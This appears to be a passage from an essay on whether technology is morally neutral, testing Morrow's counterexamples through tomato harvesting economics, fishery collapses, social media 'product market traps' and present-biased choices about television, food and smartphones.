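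*Economic Impacts on Consumers, Growers, and Processors Resulting from Mechanical Tomato Harvesting* (Kim, Schaible and colleagues, 1987) estimates how much each group gained from the harvester between 1960 and 1977. Processors are the firms that turn tomatoes into canned goods and sauces. The paper reworks an earlier simulation by the economists Brandt and French, who compared the industry with and without the machine. The harvester's value depends on what farmers would otherwise have paid for hand labour, so both sets of estimates use four assumptions about wages.

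| Cost of hand labour without the harvester | Consumers | Processors | Growers (Kim and colleagues) | Growers (Brandt and French) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At actual wage rates | 297 | 70 | 70 | −62 |
| 30% higher | 444 | 108 | 109 | −10 |
| 60% higher | 579 | 146 | 146 | 78 |
| 100% higher | 733 | 197 | 197 | 164 |

*Estimated gains in California, 1960–1977, in millions of dollars. The figures for consumers and processors are from Kim and colleagues.*

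In Brandt and French's simulation, the machine lowered the price growers received by about 7 to 20 dollars a ton after inflation, so the 15-dollar fall in the worked example is plausible. New jobs in assembly and in the canneries made up for much of the lost harvest work, though they did not necessarily go to the people who had lost it.

Whether growers as a group gained depends on the assumed shape of the supply curve, a line that shows how much growers will produce at each price. Brandt and French's line implied that growers would produce some tomatoes even at a price of zero. Kim and colleagues put a kink in the line to avoid this, which turned the losses in the first two rows into gains. They admit that the estimates depend on the shape they assume, and that statistical methods may never reveal the true one. Even if growers gained in total, most of them could have been ruined, because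 the total includes the profits of the few who expanded.

Both the harvester and the processors' market power kept prices low, which made it harder for small growers to make a living. A handful of processors bought most of the crop, so they could pay less than a larger number of competing buyers would have. Kim and colleagues calculate that growers received about 32 dollars a ton in 1977, adjusted for inflation, and would have received about 52 for the same quantity in a fully competitive market.

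None of these estimates includes the displaced farm workers, whose losses Kim and colleagues leave to other research. With Brandt and French's figure for growers, the three groups in the first row still gained about 305 million dollars in total. By a rough calculation, the workers' losses would have to average about 9,500 dollars for each of the 32,000 jobs in Winner's account to cancel that gain. With Kim and colleagues' figure, cancelling the gain in the last row would take an average loss of about 35,000 dollars a job. Harvest work was seasonal and many pickers presumably found other work, so the average loss may well have been smaller than either figure. This agrees with Schmitz and Seckler's conclusion, but nobody seems to have followed the pickers to find out. Choices notes that most of the losers were never identified.

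Money may also be the wrong measure. The consumers' gain, divided among roughly 200 million Americans, comes to between 1.50 and 3.70 dollars each over eighteen years. Hardly anyone would have noticed that amount, but a picker would certainly have noticed losing a season's wages. A dollar generally matters more to a poor person than to a comfortable one, so the pickers' losses matter more than their dollar total suggests. Some people will also think it unjust that shoppers and large growers gained at the pickers' expense without compensating them, and will count that injustice as a bad consequence in itself. Morrow does not specify how to weigh these considerations. Someone who gives them enough weight could conclude that the harvester made the world worse, but would need to justify the weighting as well as the historical claims.

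When a price change costs one person money, someone else usually gains it. In the worked example, the price falls by 15 dollars. On one ton from each farm, buyers save 30 dollars, the small grower loses 15 and the large grower ends up 5 ahead. Together, the buyers and growers are 20 dollars better off, which is the amount the machine saved in production costs. The fall in price affects only how they share that saving. But much of the saving is wages that the large grower no longer pays. If the pickers soon find work that is just as useful and well paid, society gains the output of that work and still has the tomatoes. If they remain unemployed, much of the 20 dollars is money they have lost.

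The harvester nearly meets the requirements for a counterexample to the neutrality thesis. Growers who wanted to harvest more cheaply had no vicious preference and did not have to be ignorant of the consequences. Many small growers lost their livelihoods because of the machine, although they never used one. Yet the available estimates suggest that it did more good than harm. If they are right, the harvester falls outside the first half of Morrow's formulation. Morrow uses the case only to explain how his model works. To refute the first half, he needs a strategic effect in which the losses are not matched by gains to others, as when boats with better equipment empty a fishery and everyone who fishes there ends up poorer.

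## Inventions that create collective action problems

Better fishing gear is Morrow's main example of an invention that can leave everyone who uses it worse off. Each boat that buys the gear catches more, but if they all fish as hard as they can, the stock shrinks until none of them can earn what it used to. No one gains the fish lost when a stock collapses, whereas shoppers gained what small growers lost when tomato prices fell.

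Morrow treats overfishing as a collective action problem, a situation in which each person does better by not cooperating, though all would do better if most cooperated. He claims an invention can create such a problem among people who have no vicious preferences and understand what is happening. If he is right, the first half of the neutrality thesis is false.

### Why people fail to cooperate

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest often fail to act on it. Someone who contributes to a shared goal bears the whole burden of doing so but receives only a small part of the benefit, and can usually benefit from other people's contributions without making one. Olson expected the difficulty to be worst in large groups. Three years later, the biologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to every herdsman. A herdsman who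 adds a cow keeps all the profit from it, while everyone shares the damage to the grass. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding cows until the pasture is bare, an outcome Hardin called "the tragedy of the commons".

Morrow argues that an invention can create a collective action problem that did not exist before. Fishers with traditional gear find it difficult to overfish a large fishery, however much they want to catch, so they have little need to cooperate. Industrial gear makes overfishing easy. In general, Morrow says, such an invention makes possible an activity that benefits the person who does it unless many others do it too. Once many people are doing it, no one gains by stopping alone.

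### A fishery with ten boats

Suppose ten boats share a fishing ground. With their old gear they can't take enough fish to damage the stock, and each earns 4 a year. Then someone invents a better net. If all ten boats use it but limit their catch, each earns 6, because the same fish now cost less to catch. If one boat fishes without limit while the other nine hold back, it earns 10. If all ten fish without limit, the stock shrinks and each earns only 2. If one boat holds back while the other nine fish without limit, it earns 1.

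These figures cover only the extreme cases. For the cases in between, suppose that each boat that drops its limit does the same amount of damage. If *k* other boats fish without limit, a boat that joins them earns 10 − 8*k*/9, and a boat that keeps its limit earns 6 − 5*k*/9.

| Other boats fishing without limit | Earnings if this boat holds back | Earnings if it does not | Gain from not holding back |
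|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The gain from fishing without limit is 4 − *k*/3, which is positive for every possible value of *k*. A skipper therefore earns more by fishing without limit, whatever the others do. The first boat to do so gains 4 but reduces the other nine boats' combined earnings by 5, so the fleet loses 1. Once eight of the ten boats are fishing without limit, even those eight each earn less than the 4 they earned with the old gear, and the two that still hold back earn about 1.6 each. Yet each of those two would still gain by joining in. Going back to the old net would not help, because a boat that used it would face the same depleted stock at a higher cost.

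Unlimited fishing with the new net is a collective action problem as long as the 2 it leaves each boat is less than the 6 each could get at the most efficient level of fishing. It counts against the neutrality thesis only if 2 is also less than the 4 each boat had before the invention. If unlimited fishing left each boat with 5, the fleet would lose half the gain the net made possible, but every boat would still be better off than before. Morrow does not always keep these comparisons apart. When he discusses fishing, he compares overfishing with the most efficient level of fishing. He makes the stronger claim, that a group can end up worse off than before the invention, only when he describes such problems in general.

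The years between the invention and the collapse also count. If each boat earned 7 a year for three years before its income fell to 2, it would have gained 9 in total over its old income. It would then earn 2 a year less than its old income, which would use up the gain in the fifth bad year. People who buy fish also benefit while catches are high. A fishery that recovers quickly might therefore pass Morrow's test of good consequences on balance even if its fishers have some terrible years.

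### British trawling since 1889

The longest record of how better gear affected a fishery comes from Britain. Thurstan, Brockington and Roberts (2010), in *The effects of 118 years of industrial fishing*, collected government figures on British landings of cod, haddock, plaice and other bottom-living fish from 1889 to 2007. They also estimated the total catching power of the trawler fleet of England and Wales in each year, counting one sailing trawler of the late 1880s as one unit and a powerful modern boat as many units. They then divided each year's landings by the fleet's total power that year.

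Landings per unit of fishing power have fallen by 94% since 1889, and by 99% for haddock. Total landings rose for decades as steam and then diesel engines replaced sails, and in 1938 they were more than five times the modern level. They declined over the long term after the Second World War, although the fleet's power kept growing until 1972. The 1889 fleet, which was still mostly sail-powered, landed twice as much fish in the United Kingdom as the modern fleet does.

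The 94% figure does not show that fishers are worse off than their great-grandparents. A fisher today has far more catching power than a sailor on a Victorian smack did, so income per person may well have risen. The halving of total landings is better evidence for Morrow's argument, but it has other possible causes. Iceland and other countries began to close their waters to foreign boats in the late 1960s, and European quotas have restricted catches since 1983. Thurstan and colleagues reply that landings per unit of power had already begun to drop steeply in 1957, and they regard the closures as a response to declining stocks.

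During the two world wars, catches dropped abruptly because fishing became too dangerous and navies needed the boats. According to *The Spatial Expansion and Ecological Footprint of Fisheries (1950 to Present)*, the stocks recovered after both wars, which suggests that fishing had reduced them. The same paper reports that sailing boats had already reduced local fish populations considerably off New England and Japan. The assumption in the ten-boat example that old gear is harmless therefore doesn't hold everywhere.

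Ignorance, which a defender of neutrality might blame for the trawlermen's actions, partly explains the early years, when many people believed that the sea's fish were inexhaustible. But fishers were well aware that trawling did damage, according to *Visions for the North Sea*, and a witness to an official inquiry in 1883 blamed overfishing for the decline of some grounds. By 1900, Thurstan and colleagues recount, a researcher named Garstang had shown that landings per unit of fishing power had dropped by about 39% in ten years. The fleet kept expanding for another seven decades, and ignorance is a poor explanation for most of that time.

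### The Norwegian herring

The herring that spawn off Norway were once one of the largest fish stocks in the world. In the 1950s and 1960s, fleets from Norway, Iceland and the Soviet Union caught them. Many of the boats used purse seines, nets that a crew sets in a circle around a shoal and then draws closed underneath. Sonar helped crews find the shoals, and the power block, a mechanical pulley, hauled in nets too large to pull by hand. *Variation in migration and abundance of Norwegian spring spawning herring* (Dragesund, Johannessen and Ulltang, 1997) reports that the adult stock fell from about 10 million tonnes in 1950 to almost nothing by 1968–1970. Over the same period, the death rate from fishing rose from about 0.1 to between 1.0 and 1.5. If nothing else killed herring, the boats would have gone from catching about 10% of the adults each year to catching 63–78%.

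In most fisheries, fish become harder to find as they become scarcer, so some boats give up before the stock is gone. But herring gather in dense shoals, and a fleet that can locate them may catch as much from a small stock as from a large one, so fishing can remain worthwhile until the stock has almost disappeared. Economists disagree about whether the new equipment made this worse. A conference paper, *The Norwegian Winter Herring Fishery*, links the weak connection between catches and stock size to technological change. A working paper, *The Norwegian winter herring fishery* (2008), found that the connection became stronger after sonar and the power block arrived.

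There is more agreement about which machine mattered most. Gordon and Hannesson, in *The Norwegian Winter Herring Fishery*, conclude that the power block was the main factor in the collapse. A version of their method, explained in the conference paper, predicts the size of the stock from its past size and the price of herring, then tests whether each new technology arrived at the same time as a change that the prediction missed. The stock withstood every advance except the power block. Because this kind of test depends on timing, anything else that changed when boats adopted the power block could distort the result.

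The power block was probably a necessary but not a sufficient cause of the herring collapse. Dragesund and his co-authors blame heavy fishing, but they emphasise the boats that caught young herring along the Norwegian coast, which left few fish to join the adult stock. *The Collapse of the Atlanto-Scandian Herring Fishery* adds another cause, the cooling of an ocean current off Iceland.

The losses are clearer than the causes. The catch dropped from 2 million tonnes in 1966 to 20,000 in 1971. In some years before the collapse, herring had made up more than 40% of the value of Iceland's exports. In Norway, the herring fishery had been the largest by both employment and catch, according to *The collapse of the Norwegian herring fisheries* (2004). The people who depended on herring around 1970 were plainly worse off than they had been before the new gear arrived. The stock recovered after more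 than twenty years of very restricted catches, so a full assessment would also have to include the record catches of the 1960s and everything the fishery has produced since.

Better fishing gear has so far increased the world's catch. Galbraith, Carozza and Bianchi (2017) simulated the world's fisheries in *A coupled human-Earth model perspective on long-term trends* and found that technological progress could explain most of the twentieth-century growth in catches, which quadrupled between 1950 and their peak. When they extended the same rate of progress into the future, with no restrictions on fishing, catches eventually declined. Morrow's argument is therefore well supported for particular fisheries that collapsed, but it remains a forecast for fishing as a whole.

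### Paying to get rid of an app

Fishery statistics record what boats catch, but not whether their owners wish the gear had never been invented. Economists have asked social media users nearly that question. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) defines a product market trap as a product that people feel pressured to use because others use it, although they would prefer it not to exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested for such a trap in 2023, in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in detail, and its final version appeared in the *American Economic Review* in December 2025.

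The main results come from 371 users of TikTok and 235 users of Instagram. The researchers asked each student to choose repeatedly between keeping the app and receiving various sums of money to deactivate it for four weeks. They told the students that they would carry out some of the choices for real, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. Each student answered for three situations:

1. The student leaves the app and everyone else stays. On average, users wanted 55 dollars to leave TikTok and 47 dollars to leave Instagram.
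2. The researchers have also asked all the other participating students at the same university to leave. Users now wanted 39 dollars for TikTok and 37 dollars for Instagram.
3. All the participating students leave together, including the one who is answering. Users no longer wanted payment. On average, they were willing to give up 24 dollars to make this happen for TikTok and 6 dollars for Instagram.

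In the third situation, the researchers promised to pay each of the other students the amount they had asked for, so a student who chose to remove the app for everyone did not have to feel she was imposing a loss on her classmates.

From these averages we can work out roughly how a user ranks the possible outcomes. If her well-being is 0 when nobody at her university has TikTok, it is −24 when everybody has it. She would need 55 dollars to leave while everyone else stayed, so being the only one without it would put her at −79. If everyone else left and she stayed, she would be at about 39, provided that she didn't mind her classmates' absence from the app.

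| Who does it | Boat fishing without limit | TikTok user | Instagram user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this one | 10 | about 39 | about 37 |
| Nobody | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody | 2 | −24 | −6 |
| Everybody except this one | 1 | −79 | −53 |

*Fishery earnings are in the units of the example. The other columns give average values in dollars for four weeks, calculated from the results of Bursztyn and colleagues.*

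The order is the same in all three columns. Even when most of their classmates had received an offer to leave, about 70% of users still wanted payment before they would leave. A student who would like everyone to quit therefore has a reason to keep using the app, much as a skipper has a reason to break an agreement that suits him. The apps fit Morrow's argument better than the fishery does in one respect. If nobody uses an app, its users are back where they were before it existed, so there is no equivalent of the skippers who restrain themselves and still profit from the new net. Any average below zero means that users are worse off than they would be if the app had not been invented.

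The users also meet Morrow's other conditions more clearly than the fishers do. When the researchers asked users who wanted the app gone why they kept using it, the most common answer was fear of missing out, which 40% gave for TikTok and 76% for Instagram. Nobody can reasonably condemn a student for wanting to know what her friends are doing. She also knows about the problem, since she has offered to pay to escape it.

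Users disagreed more than the averages suggest, though. 60% of TikTok's users would have paid something to remove it from their campus, but only 46% of Instagram's users would have paid to remove Instagram. More than half of Instagram's users were therefore not in a trap, and the average is negative because those who disliked it felt more strongly. When the researchers simply asked whether people would prefer a world without the app, 57% of Instagram's users said yes but only 33% of TikTok's. Some students may want a month's break from TikTok without wanting it to disappear.

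People who did not use the apps had stronger views. On average, they would have given up $65 to remove TikTok from their campus and $39 to remove Instagram, though the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people. They are worse off because of a product they never chose, as small tomato growers were because of the harvester.

To check whether students were just expressing dislike of technology companies, the researchers ran the same experiment on navigation apps such as Google Maps. Users wanted to keep these apps for everyone, and only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without them. The questions alone are therefore unlikely to have produced the negative answers about TikTok and Instagram.

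A more serious weakness is that the joint deactivation never took place, because the researchers did not recruit the required two-thirds of students at any university. Participants in the Instagram experiment had put the chance of it happening at about 45% on average, so they took the possibility seriously, but nobody knows how they would have felt after four weeks on a campus without the app. The sample was also self-selected, since only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused the Instagram study were less likely to want a world without Instagram. The figures leave out older users, performers, advertisers and small businesses, some of whom gain a lot from these platforms. The results are good evidence that an invention can trap many of its users, but they don't establish that TikTok or Instagram has done more harm than good.

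Social media companies also stand to gain from the trap in a way that has no close parallel among fishers. Bursztyn and his co-authors point out that a firm can increase demand by making it more unpleasant to go without its product. They mention Apple's iPhone, which displays messages from other iPhones in blue and those from Android phones in green, so everyone in a conversation can see who does not have an iPhone.

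### Weapons, cars and fossil fuels

Morrow briefly discusses three more examples, of which nuclear weapons are the most dramatic. Any country could become a great power by building them if no other country had them, but if all the great powers build them, all face a greater risk of annihilation. Competition among AI developers may have a similar structure. It is hard to establish whether nuclear weapons have done harm on balance, because some strategists believe that fear of them has prevented another world war. A defender of neutrality could also argue that a government willing to threaten whole cities has vicious preferences.

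Cars let people live farther from their work and their neighbours. Morrow thinks the resulting suburbs are alienating, and that a family gains little by staying in town unless others stay too. But many families like their suburbs, and cars have other benefits that he does not try to weigh.

Each person who burns fossil fuels gets heat or transport and adds so little to climate change that stopping would make no noticeable difference. The incentive is the same as in the fishery, but much of the damage will fall on people not yet born. The people who burned the fuel may have gained from it, so this is not a clear case of users making themselves worse off. To count it against the thesis, Morrow would have to weigh the harm to later generations against the higher living standards from cheap energy.

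### Are missing rules the real problem?

A defender of neutrality can reply that the fishers needed better rules rather than less effective nets. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that Hardin's tragedy is avoidable. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations without ruining them. At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers who used to fight over the best spots agreed to draw lots for them and then move along the coast day by day, so that everyone had a turn. The successful communities typically had clear limits on who could use the resource, made their own rules, watched one another, and punished first offences lightly.

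In the ten-boat example, no boat ever gains more than 4 by fishing without limit. A rule that fined every offender 5 would therefore make restraint the better choice whatever the other boats did, and each boat would earn 6 instead of 2.

The skippers might manage without fines, because they fish the same water every year. Suppose they all agree to limit their catch until somebody cheats, and to fish without limit from then on. A cheat earns 10 instead of 6 in the first year, but 2 instead of 6 in every later year, so he gains 4 once and loses 4 every year after that. If he values each year's income at more than half as much as the same income a year earlier, cheating doesn't pay. Fishing without limit therefore always pays in a single season, but not necessarily among people who expect to deal with one another for years.

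Real fisheries provide some support for this reply. When catches in the Firth of Clyde, a large inlet on Scotland's west coast, began to decline in the 1880s, local fishers and scientists asked for protection. *Ecological Meltdown in the Firth of Clyde, Scotland* (Thurstan and Roberts, 2010) reports that the authorities closed the firth to large trawlers from 1889 until 1962. By contrast, no authority could limit the herring fleets' catches, and the stock recovered only after governments restricted fishing. The number of fishing boats in the world more than doubled between 1950 and 2015 while the catch per unit of effort fell. But Mongabay's *Twice as many fishing vessels now, but it's harder to catch fish* (2019) reports that fleets in North America and Western Europe shrank slightly and their catch per unit of effort rose.

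But this reply does not save Morrow's version of the thesis, because a missing rule is neither a vicious preference nor ignorance. Someone who blames the collapse of the herring on the lack of a fisheries authority already accepts that well-informed people with ordinary preferences can do harm with a new machine. A defender could add a third clause to cover bad institutions. The thesis would then be harder to refute, but it would no longer support the conclusion that the users are at fault. Whether fishers deserve blame for failing to press for better rules is a separate question.

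An invention can also make rules necessary where people had managed without them. Under the old gear, the ten boats earned 4 each without any agreement, inspector or fines. Existing rules may also fail. Ostrom's communities were mostly small, and their members could see what their neighbours were doing. By contrast, better boats and sonar let the herring fleets work far out in the Norwegian Sea, where fishers from several countries shared no harbour, council or court.

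Rules that fit one generation of gear may be too loose for the next. *Technological development in fisheries management*, a review of changes in engines, nets and electronics, estimates that the efficiency of fishing vessels rises by an average of 3.2% a year and that fisheries managers often ignore the increase. At that rate, a government that fixed the number of boats in 2000 would have allowed about twice as much fishing by 2022. Governments may also choose weak rules. Thurstan and her colleagues report that European politicians routinely set quotas 25–35% above the levels scientists considered safe.

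Ostrom's work limits how far anyone can generalise about a particular invention. A power block may deplete the fish stock in an unregulated fishery but only save labour in a well-regulated one. A claim that the power block is harmful or harmless is therefore incomplete unless it specifies where and under what rules the block is used.

### Inventions that help people cooperate

Morrow's main examples are all inventions that make cooperation harder, although he notes in passing that some inventions can help to overcome collective action problems. Danaher develops this second idea in his IEET essay, where he credits Miles Brundage with the point that technology can make it easier to monitor what people do, and so to enforce an agreement.

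In the ten-boat example, suppose inspectors catch one offender in four. A fine would then have to exceed 16 to outweigh a gain of 4, and the owner of a small boat might be unable to pay it. If electronic trackers raised the catch rate to three in four, a fine of 5.5 would be enough. Trackers would also help skippers who rely on one another's promises, because a threat to stop cooperating with cheats works only if somebody notices the cheating.

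The same invention can help create a collective action problem and help solve it. Echo-sounding equipment helped purse seiners find the herring, and after the collapse, scientists used acoustic equipment on research vessels to track the remaining stock. Without such surveys, a government has little idea when it is safe to let the boats return. Monitoring also has drawbacks, as Danaher acknowledges, since a device that reports a boat's position to an inspector can report it to anyone else with access. History offers no general rule about whether an invention will do more to create these problems or to solve them.

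Morrow's thesis applies to each invention separately, so a good tracker does not make a destructive net neutral. Helpful inventions could cancel out harmful ones and restore neutrality only in a calculation about technology as a whole. The tracker also does not refute the second half of the thesis, because the skippers who hold back for fear of a fine want to earn a living, which is a decent preference.

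But their preferences do not explain the improvement, because the skippers wanted to earn a living just as much when they each made 2 as they do now that they each make 6. Danaher concludes that if users do not deserve all the blame for a technology's bad effects, they do not deserve all the credit for its good ones.

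## Inventions that encourage short-sighted choices

Morrow's second kind of counterexample involves a single person who uses an invention to get a small benefit now and gives up a larger one later. The loss doesn't depend on what other people do, as it does when skippers overfish. His main example is television, which is entertaining immediately. Learning an instrument, exercising or serving on a local committee can be dull or frustrating at the time, though each has larger benefits over the years. Television can therefore displace these activities even if it leaves the viewer worse off in the long run.

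Morrow attributes such choices to steeply discounting the future. Some people who do this discount at a constant rate, while others give extra weight to the present. The difference matters for his argument because only the second pattern leads people to break their own plans.

### Steady impatience and present bias

Economists usually assume that people discount at a constant rate. For each period that a person has to wait for a benefit, she multiplies its value by a factor *δ*, which is at most 1. If *u*₀ is what she gets now, *u*₁ what she gets one period later, and so on, she values the whole series at

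*U* = *u*₀ + *δu*₁ + *δ*²*u*₂ + *δ*³*u*₃ + …

With a yearly discount factor *δ* of 0.9, a benefit of 10 is worth 9 if it comes in a year and 8.1 if it comes in two. Someone who discounts this way is impatient but consistent. Moving two options a month further away reduces their values by the same proportion, so whichever she prefers today, she would also have preferred a month ago.

The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), think real people are less consistent. They imagine offering someone a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours. On the morning of 1 April, most of us would put the work off. To represent this, they use a formula with a second factor, *β*:

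*U* = *u*₀ + *β*(*δu*₁ + *δ*²*u*₂ + *δ*³*u*₃ + …)

The new factor, *β*, applies once to everything in the future. If *β* is 1, the formula matches the constant-rate one. If it is less than 1, the person has a present bias. In February, both dates lie in the future, so *β* shrinks both workloads equally and she compares 7 with 8. On 1 April she compares 7 with 8*β* and postpones the work if *β* is below 7/8 (ignoring *δ*, which hardly matters over two weeks). In *Present Bias* (2015), O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that the model is clearly not "correct", since no model is, but defend it as useful in many settings.

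### An evening at the piano

Suppose a woman can spend this evening practising the piano. Practice is tedious, so its value to her tonight is −1, but it brings her 6 in later enjoyment. Doing nothing is worth 0. She has a *β* of one half and otherwise doesn't discount, so practice is worth −1 + ½ × 6 = 2 to her, and she practises. Then someone invents television, which gives her 3 tonight and nothing afterwards. Since 3 is more than 2, she now watches television instead of practising.

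Last week, she planned to practise this evening. All the benefits and drawbacks were still in the future, so *β* shrank them equally, and she compared −1 + 6 = 5 for practice with 3 for television. Before television existed, she made the same plan and carried it out, but now she watches television instead. By the standard she used last week, the invention leaves her worse off by 2 every evening, even though her tastes and her *β* haven't changed.

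Her neighbour also counts the later benefits of practice at half, but he does so because he discounts at a constant rate, steep enough that *δ* is one half for the time between an evening's practice and its rewards. Tonight he does the same sum, 2 against 3, and watches television. Last week he would have reduced both figures by the same proportion for the extra week's wait, so television was already ahead and he planned to watch it.

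The neighbour's choice is consistent with his preferences. In ten years he may wish he could play, but he has always cared less about that distant satisfaction than about tonight's. We can say that television has made him worse off only by a standard he doesn't hold, such as the principle that a benefit is worth the same whenever it comes. Some respected philosophers defend that principle, but a defender of the neutrality thesis doesn't have to accept it. Morrow doesn't separate the two cases. His argument is therefore stronger if much ordinary impatience is present bias, and economists have tried to measure how much is.

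### How large the bias is

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) collects 220 estimates of *β* from 28 articles. In all the experiments, people divided money or tedious work between an earlier and a later date at various interest rates. People are present-biased if they take more money, or do less work, on the earlier date when that date is today. Participants were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied widely, and researchers were somewhat more likely to report results that showed a bias. According to *Temptation* (2024), once Imai, Rutter and Camerer corrected for this selective reporting, the bias disappeared for money and was small for work, with a *β* between 0.90 and 0.99.

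*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies and estimated *β* at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). The bias was stronger for consumption than for effort. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021), gave lower values of 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards, so the estimated bias has shrunk as the evidence has grown.

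The figures for money are the least relevant here. Someone who receives twenty dollars today need not spend it today, so a preference for early payment is little evidence of a weakness for early pleasure. By contrast, people enjoy a television programme or a bag of crisps as soon as they have it.

We can put these estimates into the piano example. On the night, practice is worth 6*β* − 1 to the woman. Television tempts her into a choice she had planned against only if it is worth between that and 5. If it is worth more than 5, watching is the better choice by her earlier standard too.

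| *β* | Where the figure comes from | Value of practice on the night | Values of television that upset her plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | The example | 2.0 | 2.0 to 5 |
| 0.66 | Non-monetary rewards, 2021 estimate | 3.0 | 3.0 to 5 |
| 0.75 | Non-monetary rewards, 2025 estimate | 3.5 | 3.5 to 5 |
| 0.94 | Money, 2025 estimate | 4.6 | 4.6 to 5 |
| 1.00 | No present bias | 5.0 | None |

With the 2025 estimate for non-monetary rewards, the woman would practise, because she would value practice at 3.5 and television at 3. She would abandon her plan only for television worth between 3.5 and 5, and would lose at most 1.5 an evening. So an invention can lead a person of average bias into a worse choice only if it is nearly as good as what it displaces. Morrow's mechanism does less harm than a *β* of one half suggests, though the loss may still add up over thousands of evenings, and many people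 are more biased than average.

### Television and civic life

Morrow cites the political scientist Robert Putnam, who argued in *Bowling Alone* (2000) that television was partly responsible for the decline of clubs, meetings and neighbourly trust in the United States. Putnam guessed that electronic entertainment accounted for about a quarter of the decline. Heavy viewers took less part in civic life, but that might only mean that people who are less interested in civic life watch more television.

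In *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, Benjamin Olken (2009) compared more than 600 villages on Java, Indonesia, where mountains block broadcasts to some villages but not to others nearby. A village's position behind a hill has little to do with how sociable its people are, so the comparison helps isolate the effect of television. Each extra channel that a village could receive was associated with about 7% fewer kinds of social group, and adults attended about 11% fewer group meetings. They also reported less trust in one another. Yet villages with better reception governed themselves no worse. Discussion at official village meetings was much the same, and officials stole no more from a road-building project.

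Silvio Berlusconi's commercial network Mediaset reached some Italian towns several years before others in the early 1980s. It then broadcast almost nothing but light entertainment. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei, 2019) compares the towns that received it early with those that received it later. Berlusconi's party did better by about one percentage point in the early towns when he first stood for election in 1994, and the gap lasted for five elections. People who had grown up with the channels did worse on cognitive tests as adults and were less engaged in civic life.

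Both studies make it likely that television changed how people spent their time and that some effects were unwelcome, but neither shows that viewers were present-biased. Olken's villagers may have preferred an evening of television to a meeting in advance as well as at the time, like the neighbour who never meant to practise. In Italy, the worst effects fell on people who were then children, and hardly any parent in 1982 could have foreseen them, so a defender of neutrality could attribute them to ignorance. To support Morrow's account, a study has to compare what people do with what they had planned.

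### Food that needs no cooking

Morrow's other example is cheap, high-calorie food. He allows that people sometimes eat it out of ignorance, but thinks they often do so because they discount the harm to their health. In *Why Have Americans Become More Obese?* (2003), David Cutler, Edward Glaeser and Jesse Shapiro trace the weight gain of recent decades to inventions that let factories do the cooking, such as vacuum packing, better preservatives, deep freezing and the microwave oven. Married American women without jobs spent more than two hours a day preparing meals and clearing up in 1965, and less than half as long in 1995.

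Americans had always eaten plenty of potatoes, for example, but chips were a nuisance to make at home. Between 1977 and 1995, potato consumption rose by about 30%, and chips and crisps made up nearly all of the increase. People also snacked more often, but their main meals did not get bigger. An extra 100 to 150 calories a day, about as much as in a can of sugary fizzy drink, was enough to explain the average adult's weight gain.

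Ready-made food saves waiting as well as work, and the wait alone can change what a present-biased person chooses. Suppose a snack gives 4 in pleasure and costs 6 in later ill health, and *β* is one half. If the snack is in the cupboard, it is worth 4 − ½ × 6 = 1, so she eats it. If she would have to wait until the pleasure no longer felt immediate, it is worth ½ × (4 − 6) = −1, so she doesn't eat it, even if someone else does the cooking. Imai and colleagues mention an experiment by the economist Ned Augenblick in which a delay of only a few hours reduced present bias substantially. Such a delay would hardly affect the choices of a person who discounts at a constant rate.

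Direct evidence that impatience makes people overweight is mixed. *Relationship between monetary delay discounting and obesity*, a systematic review, found 59 studies. In 29 of them, people who discounted delayed money more steeply were more likely to be obese, while another 29 found no link. Studies with better methods found a link somewhat more often, as did 10 of the 16 that gave participants a real incentive to answer truthfully. But all these studies measured impatience about money, which is a poor guide to impatience about food.

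Even if present bias explains part of the weight gain, ready-made food may have done more good than harm. Someone who saved an hour a day but gained ten pounds may think the trade was worthwhile. Cutler and his co-authors point out that a fall in the cost of food would normally benefit people, with the possible exception of those with poor self-control.

### Limits that people set for themselves

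Smartphones provide a better test of Morrow's mechanism. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and used a phone app to record their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers let a random subset set a daily time limit for each app. A new limit took effect only the next day, so people had to decide in advance. An app closed when its time ran out, and most users could not reopen it straight away.

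Although nobody paid the participants to use the limits, 78% set limits strict enough to restrict them and kept using them into the final weeks of the study. On average, people with access to the feature spent 22 minutes a day less on the six apps over twelve weeks, a drop of 16%. They were also willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. A person who discounts the future at a constant rate would have no use for the feature, because she expects to agree tomorrow with the plans she makes today.

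In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, these people still spent 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Using the apps is therefore partly a habit, and each lapse makes the next more likely. Allcott and his co-authors combined the two results in a model in which a person feels an extra pull towards the apps in the moment that she did not count when planning her use. They calculate that without this pull people would spend 48 minutes (31%) less on the apps each day.

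The effect varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that poor self-control added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The brief also lists reasons for caution. The participants had volunteered, the pandemic had just begun, and the surveys walked people through setting limits. Short videos have since become far more common, and the study included nobody under 18.

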